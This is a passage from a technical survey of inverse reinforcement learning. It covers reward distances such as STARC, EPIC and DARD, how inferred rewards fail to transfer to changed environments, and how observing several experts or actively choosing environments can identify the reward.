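Skalse and Abate's standard version uses a different canonicalisation, which picks the reward with the smallest L2 norm in each class. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses the same version and explains how to interpret its values. In the paper's interpretation, a value near 0 means that the two rewards order policies in almost the same way, a value near 1 means that the orders are almost opposite, and unrelated rewards, which are at right angles to each other, have a value near 0.5. The last figure is too low, because half the distance between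 two unit vectors at right angles is √2/2, or about 0.71.

### What the distance guarantees

Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward r₁, and J₂(π) its expected return under the learned reward r₂. Suppose an analyst replaces policy π₁ with π₂ because J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁). Under the true reward this may be a mistake, and the return it loses is called regret. A distance d is sound if there is a constant U such that, for all rewards and all such replacements,

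J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(r₁, r₂)

The term in brackets is the gap in return between the best and worst policies, so the regret is measured as a fraction of that gap. Soundness means that a small distance guarantees a small regret.

A distance is complete if there is also a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, some replacement has a regret of at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(r₁, r₂). A large distance then always means that the learned reward can lead to high regret. The definition also requires the distance between two rewards to be zero if each makes all policies equally good.

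Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is both sound and complete, so it is zero exactly when the two rewards give the same policy order. They also prove that any two sound and complete distances differ by at most constant factors. The worst regret, as a share of the total gap, is at least L times the first distance and at most U times the second, so the first distance is at most U/L times the second. The same kind of bound holds with the two distances swapped. The constants depend on the environment, so a distance of 0.1 may allow a much larger loss in one environment than in another.

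A distance also lets us measure how much ambiguity a source leaves. Skalse and Abate use the diameter of a class, the greatest distance between any two rewards in it. Every class has diameter zero for a noisy expert, while for an optimal expert the diameter is zero if all actions are optimal, but Skalse and Abate expect it to be large in most cases. In the two-state example, using the distance given in the table, the rewards that make the expert's policy the only optimal one have a diameter of about 0.83. In the most distant pairs, one reward has almost no penalty for staying in state 1 and the other has almost no penalty for leaving state 2. An agent that starts in state 1 and never moves is nearly optimal under the first reward and does as badly as possible under the second.

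### EPIC and DARD

STARC builds on two earlier distances. Gleave and colleagues introduced the first, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), to compare rewards without knowing the environment in which an agent will use them. Like STARC, EPIC starts by removing shaping, but it averages each reward over states and actions drawn independently, without using the transition function. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two resulting rewards and returns √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

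EPIC ignores the transition function, so it can't remove S'-redistribution. It treats the robot's two charger rewards as different, even though they rank all policies identically when the robot succeeds eight times in ten. This distinction is useful if the success rate may change. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance can bound regret from below in every environment. If the agent's actions affect neither the next state nor the reward, all policies have the same expected return and regret is always zero. STARC avoids this problem by measuring distance in one environment at a time.

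Gleave and colleagues prove that EPIC gives an upper bound on the regret of optimising the wrong reward, under any transition function. But the bound is proportional to the size of the true reward, and Skalse, Motwani and colleagues argue that regret should instead be measured relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. If all policies earn between 9 and 10, losing 1 is as bad as possible, however large the individual rewards are. When regret is measured relative to this gap, EPIC gives no upper bound in any environment.

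Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, point out that EPIC evaluates rewards on transitions that can't happen, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward has no training data for such events, so its values there are arbitrary. They propose an alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which draws next states from a model of the environment. In simulations of multi-agent navigation and a robot arm, DARD predicted the performance of trained policies more accurately than EPIC did.

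However, one term in DARD's formula can still involve impossible transitions. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues give an example with three states in which every action leads to the next state in a fixed cycle. Two rewards are zero for every possible transition and differ only for impossible ones, so every policy earns zero under both, but the DARD distance between the two rewards is positive. Wulfe and colleagues do not prove a regret bound for DARD. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) proposes another distance that ignores shaping, designed for samples that cover few of the possible transitions.

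Skalse, Motwani and colleagues compared the three approaches on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and four actions. They measured how well each distance correlated with the regret of optimal policies. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance that used the same L2 norm. Replacing that norm with a sum of absolute values raised the STARC correlation to 0.873.

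Distances are harder to estimate in large environments, where analysts have to rely on samples. In a simulated robot-arm task with continuous states, the estimated STARC distances ranked four alternative rewards in the expected order, with a shaped copy of the true reward closest and the negative of the true reward farthest. But the estimated distance for the shaped copy was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, when the correct value is 0. The researchers think sampling errors add up in this calculation instead of cancelling. An analyst can use estimates like these to help choose between candidate rewards, but not to confirm that the best candidate orders policies correctly.

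## Does an inferred reward carry over to a changed environment?

Suppose the two-state example changes so that action a moves the agent to the other state and action b keeps it where it is. The agent still earns 1 for acting in state 2 and 0 for acting in state 1. An analyst who watched the expert before the change may have inferred the reward shaped with Φ = V.

| State | Action | True reward | Inferred reward | Next state before | Next state after |
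|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 0 | −0.9 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | b | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | a | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | b | 1 | −0.9 | 1 | 2 |

Before the change, the two rewards ranked all policies identically. After the change, an agent trained on the inferred reward takes action b in state 1 and stays there forever. Its true return is 0, but it could have got 9 by moving to state 2 and staying there. If it starts in state 2, it leaves at once and gets 1 instead of 10.

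The agent keeps doing what the expert did, although the actions now have the opposite effects. It would do so in any environment with these states and actions, because the zero-reward action always avoids the penalties, wherever it leads. The log-policy reward α log π(a|s) has the same effect for a noisy expert. It makes all states equally good under any transition function and discount factor, so an MCE agent chooses each action with exactly the probability that the analyst recorded. An analyst who infers one of these rewards has only rewritten the policy as a reward.

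### The Lucas critique

People usually infer a reward rather than copy a policy because they want to predict or plan behaviour in new conditions. Cao and colleagues trace this motive to the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when government policy changes. A statistical model of behaviour under the old government policy is therefore a poor guide to behaviour under the new one. Economists respond by estimating preferences, which they assume stay the same, and using them to predict the new behaviour, as in the study of Danish car taxes.

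Cao and colleagues point out that predicting behaviour in a changed environment requires the reward the agents actually have, not just one that fits their observed behaviour. The log-policy reward fits perfectly, but it predicts that people will never adjust to a new economic policy, which is the mistake Lucas warned about.

### When the transitions change

Skalse and Abate first prove that this kind of failure extends to every behavioural model that S'-redistribution leaves unaffected, including the optimal, Boltzmann-rational and MCE models and any other model that derives behaviour from action values. If the analyst uses the inferred reward under a different transition function, even unlimited data from the expert cannot guarantee the right optimal policies. The difference between the transition functions can be arbitrarily small and limited to a single action in a single state.

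For example, suppose an action leads to one of two next states with equal probability. Adding 1,000 to the reward for reaching the first and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for reaching the second leaves the expected reward unchanged, so the expert behaves the same way. If the probabilities change to 0.51 and 0.49, the same adjustments raise the expected reward by 510 − 490 = 20. When the true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, the true returns of any two choices differ by at most 10, so an agent that maximises the altered reward takes this action whenever it can. If the signs are reversed, the agent avoids the action whenever it can.

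The general proof works the same way. Keeping the old expected reward fixed gives one linear equation in the rewards for the possible next states, and choosing any value for the expected reward under the new transition function gives a second. Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so the two equations always have a common solution. The data therefore don't constrain the new expected reward of any action whose transitions have changed.

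The hidden rewards can be small if the change in the environment is large. Skalse and Abate describe a grid with a slippery floor. An agent that steps right is equally likely to land on the square to its right or on either of the two squares diagonally to its right, and the other directions work the same way. One reward might give 1 for landing on any of the three squares to the right, −1 for the three to the left, and 0 otherwise. Another might give −1 for the square directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal square on the right, with the signs reversed on the left. On the slippery floor, both average 1 for stepping right, −1 for stepping left and 0 for stepping up or down. If the floor dries and the agent lands exactly where it steps, it goes right under the first reward and left under the second.

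Skalse and Abate also measure the ambiguity with the STARC distance for the new environment. Each class of rewards that fit the expert's behaviour equally well has a diameter of 1, the largest possible, because adding any positive or negative multiple of a redistribution term leaves the fit unchanged. As the multiple grows, the term outweighs the original reward, and adding or subtracting that multiple gives two rewards that come arbitrarily close to ordering policies in opposite ways. So whichever reward an algorithm returns, another that fits the data equally well lies about 0.5 or more away.

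### When the discount factor changes

An analyst may also want to use a reward with a different discount factor, for example to plan for an impatient person. Potential shaping can cause problems here, but redistribution is harmless because it doesn't change expected rewards as long as the transitions stay the same.

Shaping adds γΦ(s) to the agent's reward when it enters state s and subtracts Φ(s) one step later. With γ = 0.9 and Φ(s) = 1,000, the agent gains 900 and then loses 1,000. If it discounts by 0.9, it values the later loss at 900 and the two cancel, but if it discounts by 0.89, it values the loss at only 890 and gains 10 on each visit. In general, if an agent discounts by γ', shaping with γ adds (γ − γ')Φ(s) each time the agent enters a state s.

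In the original two-state example, let Φ be 1,000 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. An agent with γ = 0.9 behaves exactly like the expert. If γ falls to 0.89, the agent gains 10 each time it enters or stays in state 1. The true reward in state 2 is 1 per step, so the agent stays in state 1 for ever.

Skalse and Abate prove that if potential shaping doesn't change the behaviour a model predicts, a reward inferred with that model isn't guaranteed to give the right optimal policies under another discount factor. The only exception is an environment in which the choice of action never affects the probabilities of the next states. There an agent never has to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, so its discount factor doesn't affect its choices. In all other environments, every class again has a STARC diameter of 1, because the analyst can multiply Φ by any number.

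### Restricting the form of the reward

If the analyst knows that the reward has the form r(s,a), redistribution is impossible because the reward doesn't depend on the next state. Skalse and Abate note that their theorem about changed transitions then no longer applies. Yet the inferred reward still fails to carry over in the rewired example, which uses rewards of this form.

It fails because the shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s) contains the next state. To write it as a function of s and a, the analyst has to average over next states, which gives

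γ Σₛ' P(s'|s,a) Φ(s') − Φ(s)

This expression includes the old transition function. If the analyst had attached the penalty of 0.9 to ending up in state 1, regardless of the action, the agent would have gone to state 2 after the rewiring as well. But in the old environment, staying in state 1 and taking action a there were the same event, so the expert's behaviour can't show which one carries the penalty.

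| Remaining ambiguity | New transitions, same γ | Same transitions, new γ |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping of r(s,a,s') | Harmless | Can change the best policy |
| S'-redistribution | Can change the best policy | Harmless |
| Shaping averaged into r(s,a) | Can change the best policy | Can change the best policy |

The assumption that the reward has the form r(s,a) can also be false. The robot, for example, earns its reward for reaching the charger, not for setting off towards it. Skalse and Abate stress that a restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it.

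Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) show that the analyst must know a reward r(s,a) up to an additive constant for it to give the right policy under every small change to the transition function. Observing a single expert doesn't determine the reward that precisely unless the analyst narrows the candidates in advance, for instance to rewards that depend only on the state. The main alternative is to observe the expert in several environments, as *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes, or to choose those environments deliberately, as in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

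### What a bound on the rewards restores

The impossibility theorems describe worst cases. When the environment changes only slightly, the misleading rewards contain very large terms that cancel in the old environment. Few people would believe that an agent gains 1,000 from one outcome and loses 1,000 from another without any sign of it in its behaviour. This raises the question of whether limiting the size of rewards would solve the problem.

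If the expert is optimal, a limit on the size of the reward does not by itself rule out misleading rewards. Multiplying a misleading reward by a small enough positive number makes it satisfy the limit without changing the best policy for either the expert or the new agent. The limit helps only if something else fixes the reward's scale, such as a noisy expert with a known noise level.

With the scale fixed, limiting the size of the rewards can help a great deal. Suppose all rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the probabilities of an action's two possible next states shift from 0.50 each to 0.51 and 0.49. Two candidate reward functions that differ only by redistribution can then differ by at most 0.04 in the action's expected reward. Even if every action changes this much, they differ by at most 0.4 in the return of any policy when γ is 0.9.

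We can calculate the effect of shaping exactly in the two-state example. If rewards have the form r(s,a) and the expert is noisy with a known noise level, the candidates are the shaped versions of the true reward. When γ falls from 0.9 to 0.89, entering state 1 instead of state 2 brings the agent a false gain of 0.01 × (Φ(1) − Φ(2)) and a true loss of 0.89. The agent therefore chooses wrongly under a shaped reward only if Φ(1) exceeds Φ(2) by more than 89. Every reward with such a gap has at least one entry above 85 in absolute value, whereas the true rewards are 0 and 1. The table gives the corresponding threshold for other changes.

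| Change to the environment | Misleading rewards have an entry of at least about |
|---|---|
| γ falls from 0.9 to 0.89 | 85 |
| γ falls from 0.9 to 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Actions have the opposite effect 1% of the time | 47 |
| Actions have the opposite effect 10% of the time | 4.3 |
| Actions always have the opposite effect | 0.45 |

An analyst who is confident that no reward exceeds 10 can ignore the first and third changes. No such limit helps with the last change, because any limit that allows the true reward of 1 also allows misleading rewards.

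Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general guarantee of this kind for rewards r(s,a) and experts with an entropy bonus or a similar regulariser. Let D be the largest L2 distance between any two candidate rewards. If the inferred reward explains the expert's behaviour exactly, the policy it produces in a new environment falls short of the best return by at most

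2D² sin²θ / η

The return here includes the entropy bonus and is multiplied by 1 − γ. The constant η depends on the regulariser and the environment, and θ is the largest principal angle between the shaping terms of the old and new environments. With n states and m actions, sin θ is at most γ/(1 − γ) × √(n/m) times the size of the change in the transition function. Halving either that change or D cuts the guaranteed maximum loss to a quarter.

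The factor γ/(1 − γ) makes the guarantee much weaker for agents that plan far ahead. It is 9 when γ is 0.9 and 99 when γ is 0.99. The bound squares this factor, so the same change in transitions allows about 120 times as much loss at 0.99 as at 0.9, other things being equal. The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so the actual loss may be much smaller. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open how tight their bounds are.

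### Choosing among the rewards that fit

An algorithm's preferences affect which reward it picks from the feasible set. Skalse and Abate point out that if the true reward is probably simple or sparse, and the algorithm prefers such rewards, only the ambiguity among simple or sparse rewards matters. Such a preference could help, but two common ones fail in the rewired example. Among the shaped versions of the true reward, the one with the smallest L2 norm gives −0.47 for action a and 0.02 for action b in state 1, and 0.47 and −0.02 for the same actions in state 2. An agent trained on it also stays in state 1 after the rewiring, where action b still earns it 0.02 at every step. A preference for sparse rewards doesn't distinguish the true reward from the one shaped with Φ = V, because both have two non-zero entries.

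Another approach is to fix part of the reward by convention. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies how to learn a reward from behaviour in one environment, such as driving on a closed test track, and use it in another, such as city streets, where the transitions, discount factor and entropy term can differ. The analyst must specify the average reward in each state under a chosen "anchor" policy, which picks out one reward from the feasible set. The method then solves the equations for both environments together, so that errors in the first have less effect on the result in the second. The paper's theorems take the anchor as given and bound the error from limited data.

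The choice of anchor matters as much as the data. Economists often set the reward of one action to zero in every state. Doing this for action a in the original two-state example gives an inferred reward of 9 for moving from state 1 to state 2 and −9 for moving back. This reward reproduces the expert's behaviour perfectly, but after the rewiring, action b keeps the agent in state 1 and still earns 9 at every step, so the agent never leaves. To recover the true reward, the analyst would have to set the reward of action a to 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, which requires already knowing how much better it is to act in state 2.

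## What further evidence narrows the set of rewards?

An analyst who can't fix part of the reward in advance needs another kind of evidence. Watching the same expert in a different environment can help, though watching it for longer in the same one doesn't. If the expert in the two-state example has to use the other action to reach state 2 and still goes there, we learn that it wanted to reach that state, not to take the original action.

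### Designing environments for an optimal expert

Amin and Singh proposed that the analyst should choose the environments. They assume that the expert is optimal and that its reward depends only on the state. No experiment can reveal the units or zero point of such a reward, a limit they call representational unidentifiability. They call the remaining ambiguity experimental, and prove that a well-chosen series of environments can remove it.

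In the first stage of their procedure, the analyst pairs off the states and builds an environment in which the agent can stay in its state or switch to the other one in the pair. Its choice shows which of the two has the higher reward. One environment can test all the pairs at once, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best state, and a similar search finds the worst. In the second stage, an agent in any other state s can stay there for ever or accept a gamble that sends it permanently to the worst state with probability p and to the best with probability 1 − p. If the worst state has a reward of 0 and the best a reward of 1, an agent that is indifferent at p = 0.3 has a reward of 0.7 in s. The analyst finds the point of indifference by repeatedly halving the range of p, again for all states at once.

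Finding the odds at which an optimal agent changes its choice shows how much better one option is than another, whereas a single choice shows only which is better. With 100 states, 14 environments are enough to find the states with the highest and lowest rewards, and seven more determine every other reward to within 0.01. The number of environments needed grows with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the desired accuracy.

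Few analysts can build such gambles. A psychologist can move the walls of a maze but can't send a mouse to its favourite corner permanently. When the analyst can choose only from a limited set of environments, Amin and Singh select each new one greedily, picking the one guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of the remaining rewards. They prove that this rule eliminates almost as much as the best possible strategy, using only a logarithmic factor more environments. They tested it on simulated 10 × 10 mazes where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Even the best method that used a single maze misjudged some square's reward by more than 5.

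### Two noisy experts

A noisy expert reveals the size of the gaps between action values without any gambles, so the analyst needs fewer environments. Suppose two MCE experts have the same reward r(s,a) but different transition functions P₁ and P₂ or different discount factors γ₁ and γ₂. They may also be one person at two different times. Each policy gives a formula for the reward in terms of an unknown value function:

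r(s,a) = α log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σₛ' P₁(s'|s,a) v₁(s')

r(s,a) = α log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σₛ' P₂(s'|s,a) v₂(s')

The left-hand sides are equal, so subtracting one line from the other removes the reward:

v₁(s) − γ₁ Σₛ' P₁(s'|s,a) v₁(s') − v₂(s) + γ₂ Σₛ' P₂(s'|s,a) v₂(s') = α log(π₂(a|s)/π₁(a|s))

With n states and m actions, this gives nm linear equations for 2n unknown values. The equations can't determine everything, because adding a constant to the reward raises both value functions without changing either policy. Cao and colleagues call two environments value-distinguishing if this constant is the only freedom left, and prove that the two policies then determine the reward up to a constant. (The version of the last equation in their proof has the first expert's values in both sums, which is a misprint.)

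We can solve the equations by hand for the two-state example and its rewired version, in which action a moves the agent and action b keeps it in place. With α = 1 and γ = 0.9, the expert heads for state 2 about 71 per cent of the time in both environments, so the log odds are 0.9. Let D₁ be how much more state 2 is worth than state 1 before the rewiring, and D₂ the same difference afterwards. The difference between the rewards of the two actions in state 1 is

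r(1,a) − r(1,b) = −0.9 + 0.9 D₁ = 0.9 − 0.9 D₂

and the difference between the rewards of action a in the two states is

r(2,a) − r(1,a) = 0.9 + 0.1 D₁ = −0.9 + 1.9 D₂

The only solution is D₁ = D₂ = 1. The two actions in state 1 therefore have the same reward, and action a earns 1 more in state 2 than in state 1. The same calculation for action b gives the rest of the true reward, up to a constant. Recovering it requires behaviour from both environments.

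The condition of Cao and colleagues is hard to check directly in a large environment. In *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland and colleagues turn it into a test that a computer can carry out. For environments with n states and m actions, they put the coefficients of the unknown values into a matrix with nm rows and 2n columns. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank of this matrix, the number of linearly independent columns, is 2n − 1. They generated 100 pairs of random environments with 18 states and five actions, and the matrix for every pair had the required rank of 35. A grid with 100 squares also passed the test when the experts' moves went astray with different probabilities.

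The condition is simpler if only the discount factor differs. The analyst subtracts one action's transition matrix from each of the others and stacks the results, and the stacked matrix must have rank n − 1. The two-state example satisfies this condition, so observing a patient and an impatient expert would also identify the reward in that example up to a constant.

### What no number of experts can reveal

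On the chessboard from an earlier section, the agent alternates between black and white squares whatever it does, so a bonus for standing on black squares doesn't change its behaviour under any discount factor. Observing the agent under two discount factors therefore can't reveal whether its reward includes that bonus.

The same problem can remain however many environments we observe. Rolland and colleagues consider exogenous variables, such as the weather or the stock market, which affect the agent but aren't affected by it. Adding any amount to a commuter's reward for rainy days changes the return of all travel plans equally. The commuter's choices therefore show whether rain makes the bus more attractive than the tram, but not how unpleasant rain is in itself, even if we observe commuters in a hundred different climates.

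Rolland and colleagues give a second test for analysts who only want to predict behaviour in a third environment. The inferred reward is good enough if observing an expert in that environment would not narrow the set of rewards any further. They tried this on a grid where a random wind pushes the agent. After they observed experts under four wind distributions, adding another would not have narrowed the set further. The reward remained unidentified, but an agent trained on the inferred reward behaved optimally under a new distribution. The prediction would no longer be reliable if the agent could choose between a windy and a calm region, because it would then partly control the wind.

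### Rewards that depend only on the state

A restriction on the form of the reward can take the place of a second environment. If the reward has the form r(s), it is the same for every action in a state, and it cancels when we compare two actions of an MCE expert:

α log(π(a|s)/π(a'|s)) = γ Σₛ' [P(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,a')] v(s')

Cao and colleagues prove that some state-only reward explains the policy exactly when these equations have a solution v. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when any two solutions differ only by a constant. Rolland and colleagues point out that this condition on the transitions is the same as the one for two discount factors.

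In the two-state example, the equation for state 1 is 0.9 = 0.9 × (v(2) − v(1)), so state 2 is worth 1 more than state 1. The equation for state 2 gives the same result. The formula for the reward then gives r(2) − r(1) = 1. Adding a constant c to both values adds 0.1c to both rewards. This constant is the only thing left undetermined, so the feasible rewards of the form r(s,a) now form a line instead of a plane.

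The data can refute the assumption that reward depends only on the state. If the expert went from state 1 to state 2 on 71 per cent of occasions but stayed in state 2 on 90 per cent, the two equations would give value differences of 1 and 2.4, and no state-only reward could explain both. But a perfect fit doesn't confirm the assumption. An agent with the shaped reward from an earlier section, which pays 1.9 for taking action b in state 1, behaves in the original environment exactly as if its reward were 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. An analyst who assumes a state-only reward will fit this behaviour perfectly and wrongly predict that the agent goes to state 2 after the rewiring. Action b now keeps the agent in state 1, so it does best to stay there and collect 1.9 at every step.

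Adversarial IRL, a well-known algorithm that Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine proposed in 2018, relies on this restriction. It trains a model to tell an expert's transitions from those of a learning agent. The model is the sum of a reward for the state and a shaping term. Fu and colleagues argued that, if the true reward depends only on the state, the reward term recovers it up to a constant and the shaping term captures everything that depends on the environment's dynamics. Their proof assumes deterministic transitions and a "decomposable" environment, in which shared predecessors link all the states, as in the uniqueness result for LMDPs.

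Cao and colleagues object that the conditions are imprecise about the role of the choice of actions, and too weak on some readings. For example, if the agent has only one action, its behaviour reveals nothing, even if all the states are linked. In their corrected theorem, linking is necessary and sufficient if the transitions are deterministic, or if every state has as many independent actions as possible next states.

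The second condition matters when outcomes are random. Suppose there are three states. From each, action a leads to states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, while action b leads to them with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. All the states are linked, but the expert's choices show only how states 1 and 2 differ in value, because both actions have the same chance of leading to state 3. An LMDP avoids this limit because its agent can set the probability of each next state separately.

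### An expert with a deadline

An expert with a fixed number of steps left behaves differently as the end approaches, although its reward stays the same. One such expert can therefore provide the kind of evidence that otherwise requires two experts. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and colleagues, 2021) studied this case for MCE experts and deterministic transitions, and Cao and colleagues extended the analysis to random transitions.

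Suppose the expert in the two-state example starts in state 1 and takes only two actions, after which it earns nothing more. The reward r(s,a) can now depend on the action as well as the state. At the last step, the expert's choices depend only on immediate rewards. It chooses each action half the time in both states, so the two actions in each state have equal rewards. At the first step, it moves to state 2 about 71 per cent of the time. Since the immediate rewards are equal, state 2 must be worth 0.9/0.9 = 1 more than state 1 with one step to go. This means r(2) − r(1) = 1, which determines the reward up to an additive constant.

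Cao and colleagues prove that this works for deterministic transitions if the agent can remain in its starting state, can reach every state within d steps, and has a horizon of at least d + 1. The analyst must also know what reward the agent receives at the end. If the agent can never stay in place, the chessboard problem may return. Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Learning True Objectives*, using a 5 × 5 grid and a horizon of 15 steps. Each move succeeded nine times in ten and otherwise took the agent to a random neighbouring square or left it where it was. The policy determined the reward up to a constant, but not when they removed the possibility of staying in the same square.

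Shehab and colleagues use Kim and colleagues' distinction between weak and strong identifiability. A problem is strongly identifiable if any two rewards with the same policy differ by a single constant across all states and actions. It is weakly identifiable if, for each starting state, the totals of any two such rewards differ by the same constant along every possible path. Weak identifiability may be enough to rank complete paths in the old environment, but it doesn't show what each step contributed. Shehab and colleagues provide a test for strong identifiability whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Checking an earlier condition by Cao and colleagues requires going through every sequence of actions, and the number of these grows exponentially with the horizon.

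### Features, sparsity and rank

Many analysts assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, so they only need to find the weights. Rolland and colleagues apply this assumption to a model of a firm deciding how much to invest. The model has 400 states, each combining the firm's capital with its productivity, which is exogenous. To identify the reward up to a constant from two experts, the matrix needs a rank of 799, but its rank is only 552. If the analyst knows that profit is a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, the problem has three unknown weights instead of 8,000 unknown rewards, and the experts' behaviour determines all three exactly. It also determines the constant, because no weighted sum of these features has the same nonzero value in every state and action. Most of the information comes from the assumption about the features, so the result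 is reliable only if that assumption is correct.

The problem becomes harder if the reward changes over time. For an expert with a deadline, the analyst can then choose a different value function at every step, and each choice gives rewards that explain the behaviour. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, use two kinds of prior knowledge to choose among these explanations. The first is sparsity in time, which means looking for the reward that switches as few times as possible. Their algorithm starts at the deadline and works backwards, extending each period as far back as one constant reward can explain the behaviour. They prove that it finds the smallest number of switches in polynomial time. The second is low rank, which means that a small number of unknown features can generate the rewards at all times. Minimising the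 rank exactly is hard, so they solve a convex approximation instead.

Minimising the number of switches does not always identify a single reward. Suppose the reward switches just before the last step. The expert's choices at that step determine the last reward only up to an additive constant for each state, as in a one-step problem. We can add any function Φ(s) to the last reward and the corresponding shaping term, Φ(s) − γ Σₛ' P(s'|s,a) Φ(s'), to all the earlier ones. This changes both rewards without changing the expert's behaviour or the number of switches. The rule works better when the last period is long enough to determine its own reward.

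### How different is different enough?

The rank test gives a yes or no answer and assumes that the analyst knows both policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show how misleading a yes can be, using an example with two states, a reward of 1 in state 2 and 0 in state 1, and two experts with γ = 0.9 and α = 1. In the first environment, every action leads to state 1 with probability 0.75, so the expert's choices have no effect and it chooses at random. In the second, every action leads to state 1 with probability 0.25, except for one action in state 1, which does so with a slightly higher probability of 0.25 + β.

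The two environments pass the rank test for any β above zero. But if β is 0.01, the expert takes the exceptional action 49.8 per cent of the time, and an expert with exactly the opposite reward would take it 50.2 per cent of the time. An analyst would need tens of thousands of observations in that state to tell them apart, and may well infer the opposite reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour then consider a third environment, where the agent can stay in state 1 or move permanently to state 2. An agent trained on the opposite reward usually stays in state 1, and its average return, including the entropy bonus, falls from 16.2 to 11.4. (The definition of the third environment in the paper names the wrong state. As printed, it would give a loss of about 1.1 instead of the stated 4.81.)

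They therefore replace the rank test with a measure of how much two environments differ. In each environment, the averaged shaping terms that leave behaviour unchanged form an n-dimensional subspace of all rewards. The principal angles between two such subspaces generalise the angle between two planes. The smallest is always zero, because a constant reward belongs to both subspaces. The second smallest, θ₂, is zero only if some non-constant change to the reward also leaves behaviour unchanged in both environments, which is when the rank test fails. If θ₂ is tiny, some non-constant change that leaves behaviour unchanged in one environment is almost identical to one that does so in the other, and a small error in the estimated policies can cause a large error in the reward.

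Suppose the inferred reward makes both experts optimal to within a margin ε. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, in any other environment, the policy it produces falls short of the best return by at most

ε / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2))

where η and σ are constants that depend on the regulariser and the problem. The next table gives the angle between the original two-state example and three altered versions, and the factor by which the angle multiplies the bound. All three versions pass the rank test.

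| Second environment | θ₂ | 1/sin²(θ₂/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Actions always have the opposite effect | 84° | 2.2 |
| Actions have the opposite effect 10% of the time | 6.2° | 340 |
| Actions have the opposite effect 1% of the time | 0.57° | 40,000 |

An analyst who is still collecting evidence should look for environments that are as different as possible, even though a reward learned from one expert is more likely to transfer to an environment similar to the original.

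The bound is too loose to guide how much data to collect. If the regulariser is entropy, one of its factors is exp(2R/(α(1 − γ))), where R is the size of the largest possible reward, and this factor is about 485 million when R = 1, α = 1 and γ = 0.9. Using the Tsallis entropy with parameter 1/2 instead avoids the exponential factor. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open how far the constants can be reduced. Their simulations support the claim that the angle matters. They inferred rewards from two experts in a grid, one exposed to a north wind and the other to an east wind, using between 1,000 and a million demonstrations from each. Stronger winds made the two environments more different, and the inferred rewards then transferred better to a grid with a south wind and to one with no wind and rearranged actions.

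### Choosing where to look next

If demonstrations are hard to collect but environments are easy to change, the analyst can use earlier demonstrations to choose which environment to observe the expert in next. Villin and colleagues give a method for this in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume an MCE expert with a deadline and a known noise level, and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features.

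Each environment has an identifiable subspace, the directions in which changing the weights changes the expert's policy. Demonstrations there give no information about other directions. Within the subspace, directions that affect the policy more strongly need fewer demonstrations. The method tracks the total information collected in each direction. After a warm-up that visits each available environment in turn, it always picks the one that would add the most information in directions where the total is still low.

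Villin and colleagues prove that after n rounds the loss in any of the available environments is at most of order 1/n, up to logarithmic factors. The rate does not depend on how many environments are available, but having more of them lengthens the warm-up. For an environment outside the set, the bound has a second term, which measures how strongly behaviour there depends on directions that none of the available environments reveal. For instance, if an agent has never had influence over the weather, more demonstrations won't show where it would choose to live. This term doesn't shrink with n, and only adding a suitable environment to the set can reduce it.

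Actively choosing the environments for demonstrations helps more when some environments are much more alike than others. Villin and colleagues ran simulations with ten random environments and 100 demonstrations, then measured the worst loss in 1,000 new environments. When the ten all differed from each other about equally, active choice gave a loss of 0.029, compared with 0.032 for taking them in turn. When some were near-duplicates and others were unusual, the losses were 0.126 and 0.196. In that test, a reward learned from a single environment gave a loss of 0.244, which was worse than the 0.200 from copying the expert's policy.

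The largest gain came in a test with 100 random mazes, where active choice needed 20 demonstrations to reach a loss that took 100 when taking the mazes in order. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because the test used the version without the warm-up. The method often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert moved at random in these mazes, which showed that it had no preference among the ordinary squares.

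### Asking for comparisons

The analyst can also show a person two stretches of behaviour and ask which is better. Skalse and colleagues analyse these comparisons in the same way as demonstrations. They assume that the person judges each stretch by its discounted total reward. They consider judgements without errors and judgements with Boltzmann errors, which are more frequent when the two totals are close. The table shows which changes to a reward r(s,a,s') remain possible even with unlimited data from one environment and a known noise level.

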